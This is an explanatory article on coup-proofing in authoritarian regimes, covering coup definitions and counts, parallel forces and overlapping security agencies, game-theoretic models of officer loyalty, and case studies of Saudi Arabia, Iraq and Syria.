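# Coup-proofing in authoritarian regimes: parallel forces, overlapping security agencies and their military cost

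## What coup-proofing is and why rulers do it

Coup-proofing is the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. This definition comes from *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), a study of how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria held on to power. In many authoritarian states, the ruler keeps a second armed force alongside the regular army, runs several intelligence and police services that spy on officers and on each other, and gives the most sensitive commands to relatives or members of his own tribe or sect.

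One part of coup-proofing is what political scientists call counterbalancing, in which the ruler divides armed power among organisations outside the regular military's chain of command. These organisations, called counterweights, include presidential guards, militarised police forces, militias and armed security services. Some have little more than rifles. A counterweight that has tanks and artillery and can fight army units, as Iraq's Republican Guard could, is called a parallel force.

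### What counts as a coup

The best-known account of how coups work is Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1969). Luttwak describes plotters infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to displace the government from control of the rest. In Quinlivan's reading of Luttwak, a coup succeeds when a small group seizes power fast and the rest of the government and the population quickly accept the new authorities. Most of the army does not have to join, as long as it does not resist. Coup-proofing therefore aims to create structures that deny any small group this kind of leverage.

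*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for only three days, so their attempt failed. The definition does not require any deaths, and the plotters need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, made an attempt in 1962 that collapsed because he could not win over the military.

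Each part of the definition rules something out:

- In a mutiny, men disobey their officers without trying to unseat the head of government. Nepalese police who revolted over poor food rations were mutineers, since they never challenged the prime minister.
- A rebellion comes from outside the state. When the FMLN guerrillas launched their offensive in El Salvador in 1981 they urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government helped them.
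- An assassination counts as a coup attempt only if there is evidence of a wider conspiracy to take over the government. The killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 passes that test.
- Foreign conquest does not count, which excludes the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979. A president who seizes extra powers for himself does not count either.

A mutiny is harder to tell from a coup attempt while the fighting is still going on. On 29 August 2026 soldiers in Niamey, the capital of Niger, fought for several hours against forces loyal to the military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) called it a mutiny, while the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), described an apparent attempt to seize power. According to allAfrica's *The Palace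 Guard Against the Trenches*, the men were mostly young soldiers from the front, angry about losses and missing reinforcements, which suggests a mutiny. But fighting also broke out near the presidential palace and the state television station, which are common targets in a coup. Powell and Thyne tentatively entered it in their running list as a coup attempt.

### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have reason to fear their own soldiers. According to *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver 1996), civilian governments want a military strong enough to do anything they ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Feaver treats this as a case of the general problem of getting an agent to do one's will, made worse because this agent has guns and may have more coercive power than the person giving the orders. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver 2025) adds that the armed forces must be strong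 enough to protect state and society but also small and obedient enough not to threaten them.

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem that scholars of dictatorship usually call the guardianship dilemma. It applies to military rulers as well as civilians. If anything, a general who took power by force has more reason to worry, because he has shown his colleagues how to do it. Tchiani commanded Niger's Presidential Guard for twelve years before he deposed President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. He now depends on the same guard, which gets the best equipment and the safest postings, according to allAfrica.

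A ruler could shrink the army until it was harmless, but then it could not stop a neighbour or an insurgency. Which danger he takes more seriously depends on what each would do to him personally, and a coup is worse for him than most defeats abroad. A war usually gives him weeks or months to retreat, bargain or find allies, while a coup may be over in a night and comes from people who already know where he sleeps. Deposed rulers also often end up dead, in exile or in jail. Faisal II of Iraq died in the coup of 1958, and Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, fled his country in October 2025 after an elite army unit turned against him.

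Losing a war is often easier for a ruler to survive than a coup. Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Asad of Syria both lost wars, yet Quinlivan pointed out in 1999 that both were still in office and had each served longer than any American president. This is only a tendency, since an invading army can also remove a ruler, as happened to Amin. But it helps explain why rulers deliberately weaken their own armies even with enemies on the border.

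### How often coups happen

Rulers have good reason to fear coups. Quinlivan counts fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of which succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in a single year.

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010, in 94 states, and 227 of them (49.7 percent) succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Later additions have hardly changed the success rate. The working paper *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives 491 attempts since 1950, and its companion *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives 245 removals by coup up to 2024.

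Coup totals depend heavily on the definition. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists into 1,259 alleged coups and threw out nearly two-thirds of them, mostly because they found no evidence that the event had happened, no overt move to take power, or that the event was a mislabelled insurgency. The February 2026 dataset from the Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events since 1945, including conspiracies that never became attempts.

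Coups have become rarer since their peak in the mid-1960s, though not everywhere. The head of the team behind the Colpus coup dataset writes in allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted* that the risk remains comparatively high in Africa. By December 2025 the continent had seen eleven successful military takeovers since 2020, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*.

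Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) assembled data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of the three scholars' book, reports their finding that 45 percent of authoritarian regimes in the period began with a coup. Many of the rulers who tried to prevent coups had therefore staged one themselves. Geddes and colleagues also distinguish the fall of a regime from the replacement of its leader by someone in the same ruling group. This distinction is important to political scientists, although the leader loses power in both cases.

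### The tools

Quinlivan found five elements of coup-proofing common to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. He took the list largely from Donald Horowitz, a scholar of ethnic conflict. Horowitz had noted that colonial powers recruited their local troops on much the same principles.

1. Special loyalties. The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup from his family, tribe or sect, and applies looser standards to everyone else.
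2. A parallel force. It reports to the ruler through some channel other than the defence ministry and stands between the army and the capital.
3. Overlapping security agencies. Several services watch the military and one another, and each has its own line to the top.
4. Technical expertness. The regime trains regular officers properly in the technical side of their profession.
5. Money. Somebody has to pay for the extra forces and agencies, and for the subsidies that tie whole groups to the regime.

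Quinlivan uses simple arithmetic to show why the first two belong together. The Alawites, the Asads' religious minority, made up roughly 12 percent of Syria's population, or 120 of every 1,000 people. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, they would supply 120 × 0.114, or about 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000, while the conflict in Northern Ireland required about 20 security force members per 1,000. So a loyal minority can just about police a country if nearly all its young men do nothing else. Filling a large army is even harder. To fill the lower ranks of one division, about 10,000 men, a community must number more than 70,000 even if every man in the age group serves.

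A ruler who wants a big army must therefore recruit it from people he does not trust, so he needs another force to counter it. This parallel force can be much smaller than the army. It must be able to engage, and perhaps beat, any disloyal units near the palace, but it need not be able to win a civil war. Quinlivan insists that it be a real military force with the same kinds of weapons as the army, so that officers take it into account when they judge a coup's chances. Its members must also believe that they can face the disloyal units.

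Quinlivan argues that expertness, the surprising item on the list, makes officers less dangerous to the ruler. A well-trained officer who faces a parallel force plans for the worst case and concludes that he needs several times its combat power. He must then bring in more units, which adds conspirators and messages that the security services may intercept. His training also makes him want detailed plans and full readiness before he moves, and a conspiracy can rarely provide either. The argument works only where a credible parallel force already exists, because without one the same training might help officers carry out a coup.

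Many rulers also limit what the army can practise. The Saudi air force commonly restricts fuel for training flights, which keeps its aircraft from flying far. Other regimes ration ammunition or forbid large exercises, so that a commander near the capital lacks the ammunition or the experience of working with neighbouring units that he would need for a coup.

The remaining tools concern personnel. Purges remove officers whom the ruler suspects. Saddam Hussein began a massive purge of the ruling party and its top council the month after he became president in 1979. More recently, allAfrica reports that Mali's junta arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel after an alleged coup attempt in August 2025, and forced several senior officers into retirement that December. Rotation moves commanders to new posts before their troops become attached to them, and high pay gives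 officers something to lose. Promotion by loyalty puts men the ruler trusts in important jobs. Saddam used party files that recorded each member's tribal ties to decide whom to place at the centre and whom to send to the edges.

### The professional army as an alternative

Other scholars argue that a ruler should keep the army in one piece and make it more professional. The standard statement of this view is the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). In his account, professional officers have expertise, a sense of responsibility to society, and a corporate character, meaning that they see themselves as one body set apart from civilians. They stay out of politics because they regard it as someone else's profession. If he is right, the guardianship dilemma largely disappears, because a ruler can have a strong army without having to fear it.

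According to Quinlivan's summary, S. E. Finer, a British scholar of military rule, objected in *The Man on Horseback* that the motives that keep soldiers from intervening can also lead them to intervene. For example, officers who feel responsible to the nation may decide that the government is ruining it. A corps with a strong identity has its own interests, such as its budget and control over promotions, and the solidarity to defend them. After the Cold War, Feaver found neither Huntington's model nor that of his main rival, the sociologist Morris Janowitz, attractive.

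Coup-proofing rulers adopt only the part of Huntington's idea of military professionalism that suits them. In Quinlivan's account, they encourage strictly technical expertise but try to break down the officers' corporate identity. A fully professional corps would be a group of armed men who trust one another, which these rulers want to avoid.

### What the evidence has to answer

Quinlivan treated the survival of the Saudi, Iraqi and Syrian regimes as the essential proof that coup-proofing works. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and coup attempts were declining worldwide in the same decades. Quinlivan also mentions other reasons for the decline in leading Arab countries, including officers' loss of prestige after military defeats and the growing influence of civilian technocrats. Some of the decline in Iraq and Syria might therefore have happened without coup-proofing.

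These measures may deter coup attempts or make them fail, and it helps to consider the two effects separately. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* stresses that plotters do not move without some expectation of winning. If a new guard force scares off the weak conspiracies, only the strong ones go ahead, and the success rate could stay at one half even though the ruler is much safer. A guard might also deter nobody but defeat most of those who try. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them as an excuse for repression. A year in which the secret police break up a real conspiracy in time therefore looks the same in their data as a year in which nobody conspired.

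The claim that coup-proofing weakens armies in war needs its own evidence, because a ruler who is secure at home may still fight wars badly. Quinlivan thought that Iraq and Syria had accepted weaker armies in exchange for protection from coups. Their politicised armies could not reach their potential while their leaders diverted resources to protecting themselves. Testing the claim requires a measure of military effectiveness, meaning how well a force turns its soldiers and weapons into results in battle, regardless of how many it has. Iraq's defeat in 1991 is weak evidence on its own, because the country faced a coalition led by the United States and might well have lost with any army it could have built.

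## What formal models say about guards and rivals

Whether a second armed force protects a ruler depends largely on what the other officers do once a coup begins. Most of them are in neither the plot nor the ruler's inner circle, and they must choose a side within hours, with poor information. Political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, to work out when such officers stay loyal and how a ruler can keep them loyal.

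### Why officers join the likely winner

The political scientist Naunihal Singh based *Seizing Power* on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. War on the Rocks reports that Singh found two common ideas about coups inadequate: that a coup is a small battle, which the side with more force wins, and that it resembles an election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed. They thought of themselves and their soldiers, and chose the side that was more likely to win.

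Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what he expects the others to do. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer gains 5 if he is on the winning side and loses 10 if he is on the losing side, and that the coup's chance of success, p, equals the share of officers who join it. Joining is worth 5p − 10(1 − p) and staying loyal is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p, so joining is better whenever p is above one half. The same officers with the same grievances will therefore carry out a successful coup if they all expect each other to join, but let it fail if they all expect each other to stay in barracks.

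In this calculation, an officer's political beliefs do not affect his choice unless his own unit can tip the outcome. An officer who hates the ruler might value the ruler's fall at an extra 3, but he gets that 3 whichever side he took.

Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes them bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup. According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is something everybody knows and knows that the others know. A private message may persuade one brigade commander that the coup has support, but he still doesn't know what the other commanders have heard. A broadcast reduces that uncertainty, which helps explain why plotters try to seize the television station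 so early.

Singh also finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This fits his theory, because a general, unlike a sergeant, can plausibly claim to speak for the whole army. But it also fits the view of coups as battles, since generals command more troops. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that one of Singh's own examples collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. These officers seem to have acted out of loyalty, without waiting to see who would win. Expectations probably matter most to the undecided majority, and a few committed men in the right place can still stop a coup before that majority has to decide.

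### Making a plot harder to keep secret

A counterweight can protect the ruler by obstructing plotters before they act. As Quinlivan argued, the more units a plot needs, the more chances the security services have to discover it.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each unit that the plotters approach reports them with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A plot that needs three units stays secret with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and one that needs eight units stays secret with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Forcing plotters to recruit five more units therefore raises the ruler's chance of hearing about the plot from 27 percent to 57 percent, even though no unit has become more loyal.

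If the units instead all report or all keep silent together, because their commanders share a grievance or belong to the same clan, the plot stays secret with probability 0.9 whether it needs three units, eight or eighty. The extra units add nothing to the ruler's safety, although he still has to pay for them. Most real cases would fall in between. If the units behave as a block half the time and independently the other half, a plot that needs eight of them stays secret with probability 0.67.

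Correlated loyalty, the tendency of guards and monitors to be loyal or disloyal together, is a problem for rulers who recruit all their guards from one family or sect. Shared origins may make each guard more loyal in ordinary times, but if the whole group turns against the ruler, nobody is left to warn him.

Dividing the forces also makes it harder for plotters to reach agreement. Commanders in a single army often meet without arousing suspicion, while the heads of rival forces rarely do. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Erica De Bruin's book on counterbalancing, plotters may have to appeal for support in public without having agreed on anything beforehand. In Singh's terms, they must then create the expectation of success on the day of the coup.

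### Giving the guard a reason to fight

A counterweight can also protect the ruler after a coup has started, because its members may have more to lose from a change of government than ordinary soldiers do. In a second invented example, a coup succeeds with probability 0.6 if the guard waits and 0.3 if it resists. A guard that resists loses 1 whatever the outcome, and a further 10 if the coup succeeds. The 10 covers everything that happens to defeated resisters, including the loss of their posts. A guard that waits loses 8 if the coup succeeds, because the new rulers disband it, and nothing otherwise.

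The guard's expected payoff is 0.6 × −8 = −4.8 if it waits and −1 + 0.3 × −10 = −4 if it resists, so it fights. An army officer who will keep his post under either government expects a payoff of 0 from waiting and −4 from resisting, so he stays in his barracks even if he does not dislike the ruler.

The plotters could try to buy the guard off. With these numbers, the guard waits if its loss from disbandment would be less than about 6.7, so a pension or a transfer into the army might reduce the loss enough. But the guard has to believe the offer, and the plotters will have good reason to break their promise once they hold power, because the fallen ruler might use an intact guard to retake it. Game theorists call this a commitment problem. In the sixteen coup attempts she examined, De Bruin found this problem much more prominent than the difficulty of coordinating, according to The Strategy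 Bridge.

The guard also has to be strong enough to lower the coup's chances substantially. If resistance only lowered them from 0.6 to 0.5, resisting would be worth −6 and the guard would do better to wait. It resists only if it can bring the coup's chances below 0.38. This may be why Quinlivan insisted that a parallel force be well armed and confident.

Plotters can undermine that confidence. If they convince the guard that the coup will succeed with probability 0.95 whether or not the guard resists, waiting is worth −7.6 to the guard and resisting is worth −10.5. Even a guard that strongly opposes the coup will then give up without a fight. A well-armed guard therefore still needs a way to find out what is really happening, and a ruler who isolates its commanders from the army may make them easier to bluff.

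Obstructing a plot and fighting a coup require different arrangements. The ruler needs many independent informants to obstruct plotting, and these can be unarmed clerks with telephones. He needs at least one force with heavy weapons and privileges that depend on him personally to fight a coup. Either arrangement can deter a coup if the plotters know about it in advance.

### Able servants and loyal ones

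The ruler must also decide whom to put in charge. Able subordinates are more useful but also more likely to betray him, which scholars call the loyalty–competence trade-off. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, was the first paper to model this trade-off in autocracies, according to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach.

In one model, a dictator has an agent, the vizier, who is supposed to protect him from an enemy. The dictator chooses how competent a vizier to hire and what to pay him. The vizier then learns something about the enemy's strength and chooses whether to serve or betray the dictator. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) point out in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that competence in this model means judging the enemy well, and that the vizier betrays the dictator by doing nothing about the enemy.

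A vizier with good judgement is more tempted to betray the dictator and costs more to keep loyal. In another invented example, suppose that a vizier would gain 6 from betrayal when facing one kind of enemy and lose 10 when facing another, and that both kinds are equally likely. If he cannot tell them apart, he would lose 2 on average by betraying, so he stays loyal without any special reward. If he can tell them apart, he waits for the enemy that makes betrayal profitable, and the dictator would then have to pay him at least 6 to keep him loyal.

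The dictator therefore hires someone less competent than the best candidate available. He avoids someone wholly incompetent, who would waste money and troops on enemies who were never dangerous.

One of the two authors later called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) and compared it to the simple pictures of the atom in school physics. He thought such models were often impractical for precise forecasts but well suited to illustrating how dictators choose officials. The vizier in the model also does not seek the throne. Zhaotian Luo, Spencer Pantoja and Gehlbach are working on a model in which the vizier can try to take the ruler's place through a palace or military coup.

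McMahon and Slantchev's more basic objection is that a vizier who is poor at judging enemies is presumably also poor at defeating them, so a dictator who hires one to save on salaries may not survive.

### How a strong enemy can keep an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev argue that the guardianship dilemma, as scholars usually state it, overlooks the fact that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. The officers who deposed President Amadou Toumani Touré of Mali in March 2012, for example, still faced the Tuareg rebellion.

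Their own model has two players, a ruler and a general, and three steps:

1. The ruler chooses the social group from which to take the general, how competent he should be, and how many resources to give him.
2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup.
3. Whoever survives faces a threat of size T from outside the government, which can be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion.

The general's strength, s, is his competence multiplied by his resources. He beats an outside threat of strength T with probability s/(s + T). The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). A general who beats the threat gets 1 if he has first seized power, and b if he has stayed loyal, where b is the benefit his social group enjoys under the existing order. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c whether or not it works, and anyone who loses a fight gets nothing.

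Loyalty is therefore worth b × s/(s + T), while a coup is worth s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c. Setting one against the other gives the condition for loyalty:

T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)]

A large outside threat, T, helps satisfy this condition. It reduces the value of ruling and the value of serving in the same proportion, because the general gets neither if the enemy kills him, but it doesn't change the cost of the coup. Once the threat is large enough, the general's gain from ruling instead of serving is less than that cost.

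McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25, c = 0.30 and a general whose competence is 16. Under their formulas, a ruler facing a threat of 4 would with these values like an army of strength 4. The general gets more from loyalty (0.125) than from a coup (0.10), so he stays loyal and the ruler can arm him fully. Against a weaker threat of 1, the ruler would like an army of strength 3, but the general would then get more from a coup (about 0.26) than from loyalty (about 0.19). The ruler therefore cuts the army's strength to about 2.2, which lowers its chance of beating the threat from 75 to 69 percent.

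If the ruler knows how large the threat is, he can always find a level of resources that keeps the general loyal. No coups then occur, although the army is sometimes weaker than it should be. McMahon and Slantchev find this puzzling because in reality armies overthrow governments fairly often.

The model also implies that coup-proofing, including with parallel forces, makes the army stronger, because the ruler can give it more without prompting a coup. If the ruler's own defences had a strength of 2 instead of 1, a coup by the army of strength 3 would be worth only 0.15 to its general, less than the 0.19 he gets from loyalty. The ruler could then give the army everything it needs. Raising the cost of a coup from 0.30 to 0.40, or the general's benefit under the existing order from 0.25 to 0.35, has the same effect.

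That result depends on the assumption that the ruler's guards cost nothing, take no men or tanks away from the army, and never betray him. The model also assumes that a single general controls the whole army, so he never has to worry about which side the other officers will join. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that some protective measures, such as making it hard for commanders to coordinate, could also harm the army's performance against an enemy, and they say they have not built a general model of coups.

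### When the general knows more than the ruler

To explain why coups happen at all, McMahon and Slantchev drop the assumption that the ruler and the general both know the size of the threat. Generals specialise in judging enemies and have better intelligence about them, so the ruler may have to decide how strong an army to build when only the general knows how strong the enemy is.

With the same values, the ruler must choose between an army of strength 2.2, which will be loyal in any case, and one of strength 4, which is suited to fighting the stronger enemy. The table gives his chance of surviving both a possible coup and the outside threat.

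| Army's strength | Threat is really 1 | Threat is really 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | General loyal, ruler survives with probability 0.69 | General loyal, ruler survives with probability 0.35 |
| 4 | General attempts a coup, ruler survives with probability 0.04 | General loyal, ruler survives with probability 0.50 |

The ruler is badly prepared if he builds the small army and the enemy turns out to be strong, but building the large army against a weak enemy gives the general the means for a coup and little to fear from the enemy afterwards. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the risk of a coup comes from uncertainty about how serious the threat is, not from a serious threat in itself, and that overestimating the threat is the more dangerous mistake for the ruler.

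With these numbers, the model's explanation of coups also seems limited. Once the cost of the army is included, the ruler does better with the large force only if he puts the chance of a weak threat below about 4 percent. A ruler whose beliefs are right on average would therefore face a coup less than 4 percent of the time. Other values would give other figures, but here a ruler who understands his position would seldom choose the large force. Frequent coups would require rulers who are overconfident in judging the enemy, or causes outside the model.

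### An army that stands aside

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who does not attempt a coup always fights the outside enemy. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, also allows the army to be disloyal by declining to stop a popular uprising or rebellion that threatens the ruler.

The players are again a ruler and his army, along with a movement of outsiders who want to replace the regime. The ruler chooses how competent his army will be. The army can fight for him, stage a coup, or stand aside, depending on how it would fare under a new government. Paine argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to take risks for the ruler, even if they don't want to overthrow him.

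A simplified example, with numbers that are not Paine's, shows how this affects the ruler's choice. Suppose the army values its place under the ruler at 10, loses 3 by fighting, and gets nothing if it is defeated. An able army wins with probability 0.8 and a less able one with probability 0.6. A moderate opposition would keep an able army in good condition, which would be worth 7 to its officers, but would have less use for a less able army, which would get 2. A radical movement would destroy either army.

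| Outsiders | Army | Value of fighting | Value of standing aside | What the army does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Able | 5 | 7 | Stands aside |
| Moderate | Less able | 3 | 2 | Fights |
| Radical | Able | 5 | 0 | Fights |
| Radical | Less able | 3 | 0 | Fights |

The ruler is safer with the worse army against moderates, since it gives him a 60 percent chance of survival while the better one lets him fall, but he wants the better army against radicals. Paine concludes that rulers prioritize competence only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite and the officers know they would go down with the ruler.

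A ruler often gives his presidential guard privileges that no successor would continue, and recruits it from a community that would suffer if he fell. This makes the guard less useful to a future government and so more likely to fight for the present one.

### Where the models conflict and how to test them

Egorov and Sonin expect rulers to hire mediocre subordinates, while McMahon and Slantchev expect them to hire the best and limit their resources. They disagree because they model competence differently. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, only competence multiplied by resources matters, so competence works exactly like extra weapons. A general of competence 16 with a quarter of a unit of resources fights as well as a general of competence 8 with half a unit, and is just as dangerous to the ruler, but costs half as much to equip. A ruler who fears an able general can therefore give him fewer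 weapons and save money. In Egorov and Sonin's model, competence is knowledge, which the ruler cannot ration in the same way.

Each assumption seems right for some officers. A gifted tank commander poses little danger without fuel, but an officer skilled at judging people and timing could do a lot of harm with one battalion, and cutting his budget would not reduce that skill.

To test the two models, researchers would need to look at officers' careers separately from the army's resources, because a badly led army and a badly supplied one may lose in much the same way. Egorov and Sonin's model predicts that insecure rulers will pass over or dismiss officers who have proved themselves in battle, while McMahon and Slantchev's predicts that such officers will keep their jobs but receive less ammunition and fewer troops. McMahon and Slantchev cite the fate of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after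 the Iran–Iraq War as evidence for their view.

Paine disagrees with McMahon and Slantchev about the effect of a strong threat. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a strong threat makes the army loyal because a general whom outsiders defeat gets nothing and cannot avoid the fight. In Paine's model, the army can stand aside and may keep its position afterwards. If McMahon and Slantchev's general had this option, he would abandon the ruler if standing aside left him with even 0.15, since loyalty against the threat of 4 was worth only 0.125 to him. A stronger enemy makes loyalty worth less and standing aside more attractive, so a strong threat could keep the general from staging a coup and also persuade him to let the ruler fall.

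Paine's argument therefore implies that the outsiders' plans for the army matter as well as their strength. Researchers could test this by comparing uprisings whose leaders promised to keep the officer corps with those whose leaders promised to abolish it. They would need more than lists of coups, because an army that stays in barracks while a crowd storms the palace has not attempted a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition. On such lists, a ruler might appear to have solved his coup problem just before his army lets a revolution overthrow him.

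McMahon and Slantchev predict that coups should be most common in peacetime, especially after a long peace, when generals and politicians have had little evidence to reconcile their views of the enemy. Coups should be less common in a crisis and rarest in a long war. McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge's finding that coups are less likely in wartime, which fits this prediction, but they acknowledge other possible explanations, such as officers at the front having fewer opportunities to plot. A better test would measure how far a ruler and his generals disagree about the enemy, but this is hard because neither side has much reason to publish its estimates.

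Some cases fit the prediction badly. Mali's officers overthrew Touré during a serious rebellion, and the soldiers who fought in Niamey in August 2026 were reportedly angry about losses at the front. In the model, war affects the general only by changing his chances of survival, so the model leaves out any new grievance against a government that sent him to fight without enough men or ammunition.

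Military budgets are a poor guide to coup risk. McMahon and Slantchev point out that official spending figures combine officers' pay and pensions with training and equipment. In their model, better pay makes a coup less attractive, while better equipment makes it more likely to succeed. A study that uses only total spending could therefore find no effect on coups even if both effects were large.

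## Parallel armies in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

A ruler has to recruit, arm and pay the forces that protect him, and decide where to station them and who should command them. McMahon and Slantchev's model assumes instead that these defences have a fixed strength and cost him nothing. Quinlivan's 1999 comparison of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria is the founding case study of how rulers organise such forces. Saddam Hussein ended up with one guard force inside another, while Hafez al-Asad kept several side by side. The Saudi royal family put a tribal army between its capital and its regular army.

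### What a parallel force has to do

Quinlivan distinguishes parallel forces from bodyguards, who stay close to the ruler and his associates to stop assassins. A parallel force has to stop army units moving on the palace or the ministries, so it needs the same kinds of weapons as those units, though far fewer men than the whole army. The sociologist Morris Janowitz predicted that militarised police might balance armies, but Quinlivan replies that this has not happened where the army has heavy weapons.

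The force also needs a garrison near the capital and a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry, so that a defence minister plotting a coup cannot order it to stand down. Its men must have a special tie to the regime, usually through family, tribe or religion.

Quinlivan took the strength of the three countries' ground forces from a 1998 military yearbook:

| Country | Regular army | Parallel forces |
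|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3 armoured, 5 mechanised and 1 airborne brigades | National Guard: 3 mechanised and 5 infantry brigades |
| Iraq | 3 armoured, 3 mechanised and 12 infantry divisions | Republican Guard: 2 armoured, 3 mechanised and 1 infantry divisions; Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades; Special Forces: 2 brigades |
| Syria | 6 armoured and 3 mechanised divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division; Special Forces: 1 division |

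A division usually contains several brigades, so the Saudi forces were much smaller than those of the other two countries. Rulers evidently don't need a fixed ratio of parallel to regular forces to feel safe, since the Saudi Guard had almost as many brigades as the army, whereas the Syrian army had more than four times as many divisions as the guards.

### The arithmetic of trust

The number of people a ruler trusts limits the size of his guard. Alawite men aged 20 to 39 could supply at most 13.7 security men per 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan shows that adding every Alawite man in his forties would raise the figure only to 18.4, still short of the 20 per 1,000 needed in Northern Ireland.

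The other two rulers had even smaller inner circles. Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, made up about 0.1 percent of Iraqis. Men aged 20 to 39 were 13.9 percent of the population, so the tribe could supply 0.14 men of that age per 1,000 inhabitants. The Saudi royal family, at about 0.2 percent of the population, could supply roughly 0.3 per 1,000.

A ruler can recruit from a larger group. Sunni Arabs made up about 20 percent of Iraqis, or 200 in every 1,000. If 13.9 percent of them were young men, they could have supplied nearly 28 men per 1,000 Iraqis, and seven in ten of those men would have been enough to reach the Northern Irish level. But Iraq's Sunni Arabs numbered in the millions, and many of them had no personal reason to defend Saddam. All these figures are rough because Iraq's last publicly available census dated from 1977 and Saudi population figures had long been unreliable.

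Large army units are just as hard to fill. Given Iraq's age structure, a community needs at least about 72,000 people (10,000 ÷ 0.139) to supply the 10,000 lower-ranking men of one division.

The rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria kept two kinds of army. They recruited the large one from nearly everybody and stationed most of it on the borders and likely invasion routes. They recruited the small one from people they trusted more and kept it near the capital. Quinlivan considers this a military gain as well as a precaution against coups, because it gives the ruler a larger army than his trusted communities could fill. However, the gain is smaller than the army's size suggests, because the best units may be unavailable for a foreign war.

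### Iraq's guard within a guard

The Baath Party took power in Iraq in July 1968, purged the officer corps and built up two forces to balance the remaining army. One was the Popular Army, a party militia with light weapons and little training. It grew to perhaps 650,000 men during the 1980–1988 war with Iran and mostly guarded rear areas and quiet parts of the front. It was a counterweight but hardly a parallel force, because it had too few heavy weapons to stop an armoured brigade from reaching the palace.

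The other was the Republican Guard, which before 1968 had been a small formation in the capital. Saddam filled it with Baathists from the army and, increasingly, with men from his home town of Tikrit. At the start of the war with Iran it consisted of one large mechanised brigade. In a country of roughly 13 million people, Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, would have had about 13,000 members, of whom only about 1,800 were men aged 20 to 39. The tribe could not have filled even one brigade of perhaps 3,000 men by itself.

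Saddam at first kept the Guard out of the war. The army reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr within days of invading in September 1980 but could not drive out the defenders. He then sent in the Guard brigade and a special forces brigade after a hurried course in urban fighting, and the Iraqis captured the city on 24 October. Even then, one unit went back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

By 1986 Iraq's Republican Guard had seven brigades. In March 1987 Saddam Hussein met his commanders and senior officials, who feared that the country's defensive strategy might end in defeat. According to Quinlivan, they decided to turn the Guard into an offensive force. It grew to 28 brigades in six commands, each roughly equivalent to a division.

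A force of that size was too large to fill from the regime's inner circle. Even if every young man served, six divisions with 10,000 men each in the lower ranks would need a community of about 430,000 people, more than twenty times the size of Saddam's tribe. By 1982 the regime had begun specially recruiting from other tribes, particularly the Jubbur. Now it also drafted college students and transferred capable officers and soldiers from the army. It had to screen and reward these men because it could no longer rely on kinship.

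The expansion helped Iraq in the war but made the Guard less suitable for its original purpose. The Guard now had many of the same sorts of people as the army it was supposed to check, along with better weapons and its own headquarters for large operations. It carried out the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 without the knowledge of the army's chief of staff, according to his later account. Its commanders might have been able to seize Baghdad in the same way.

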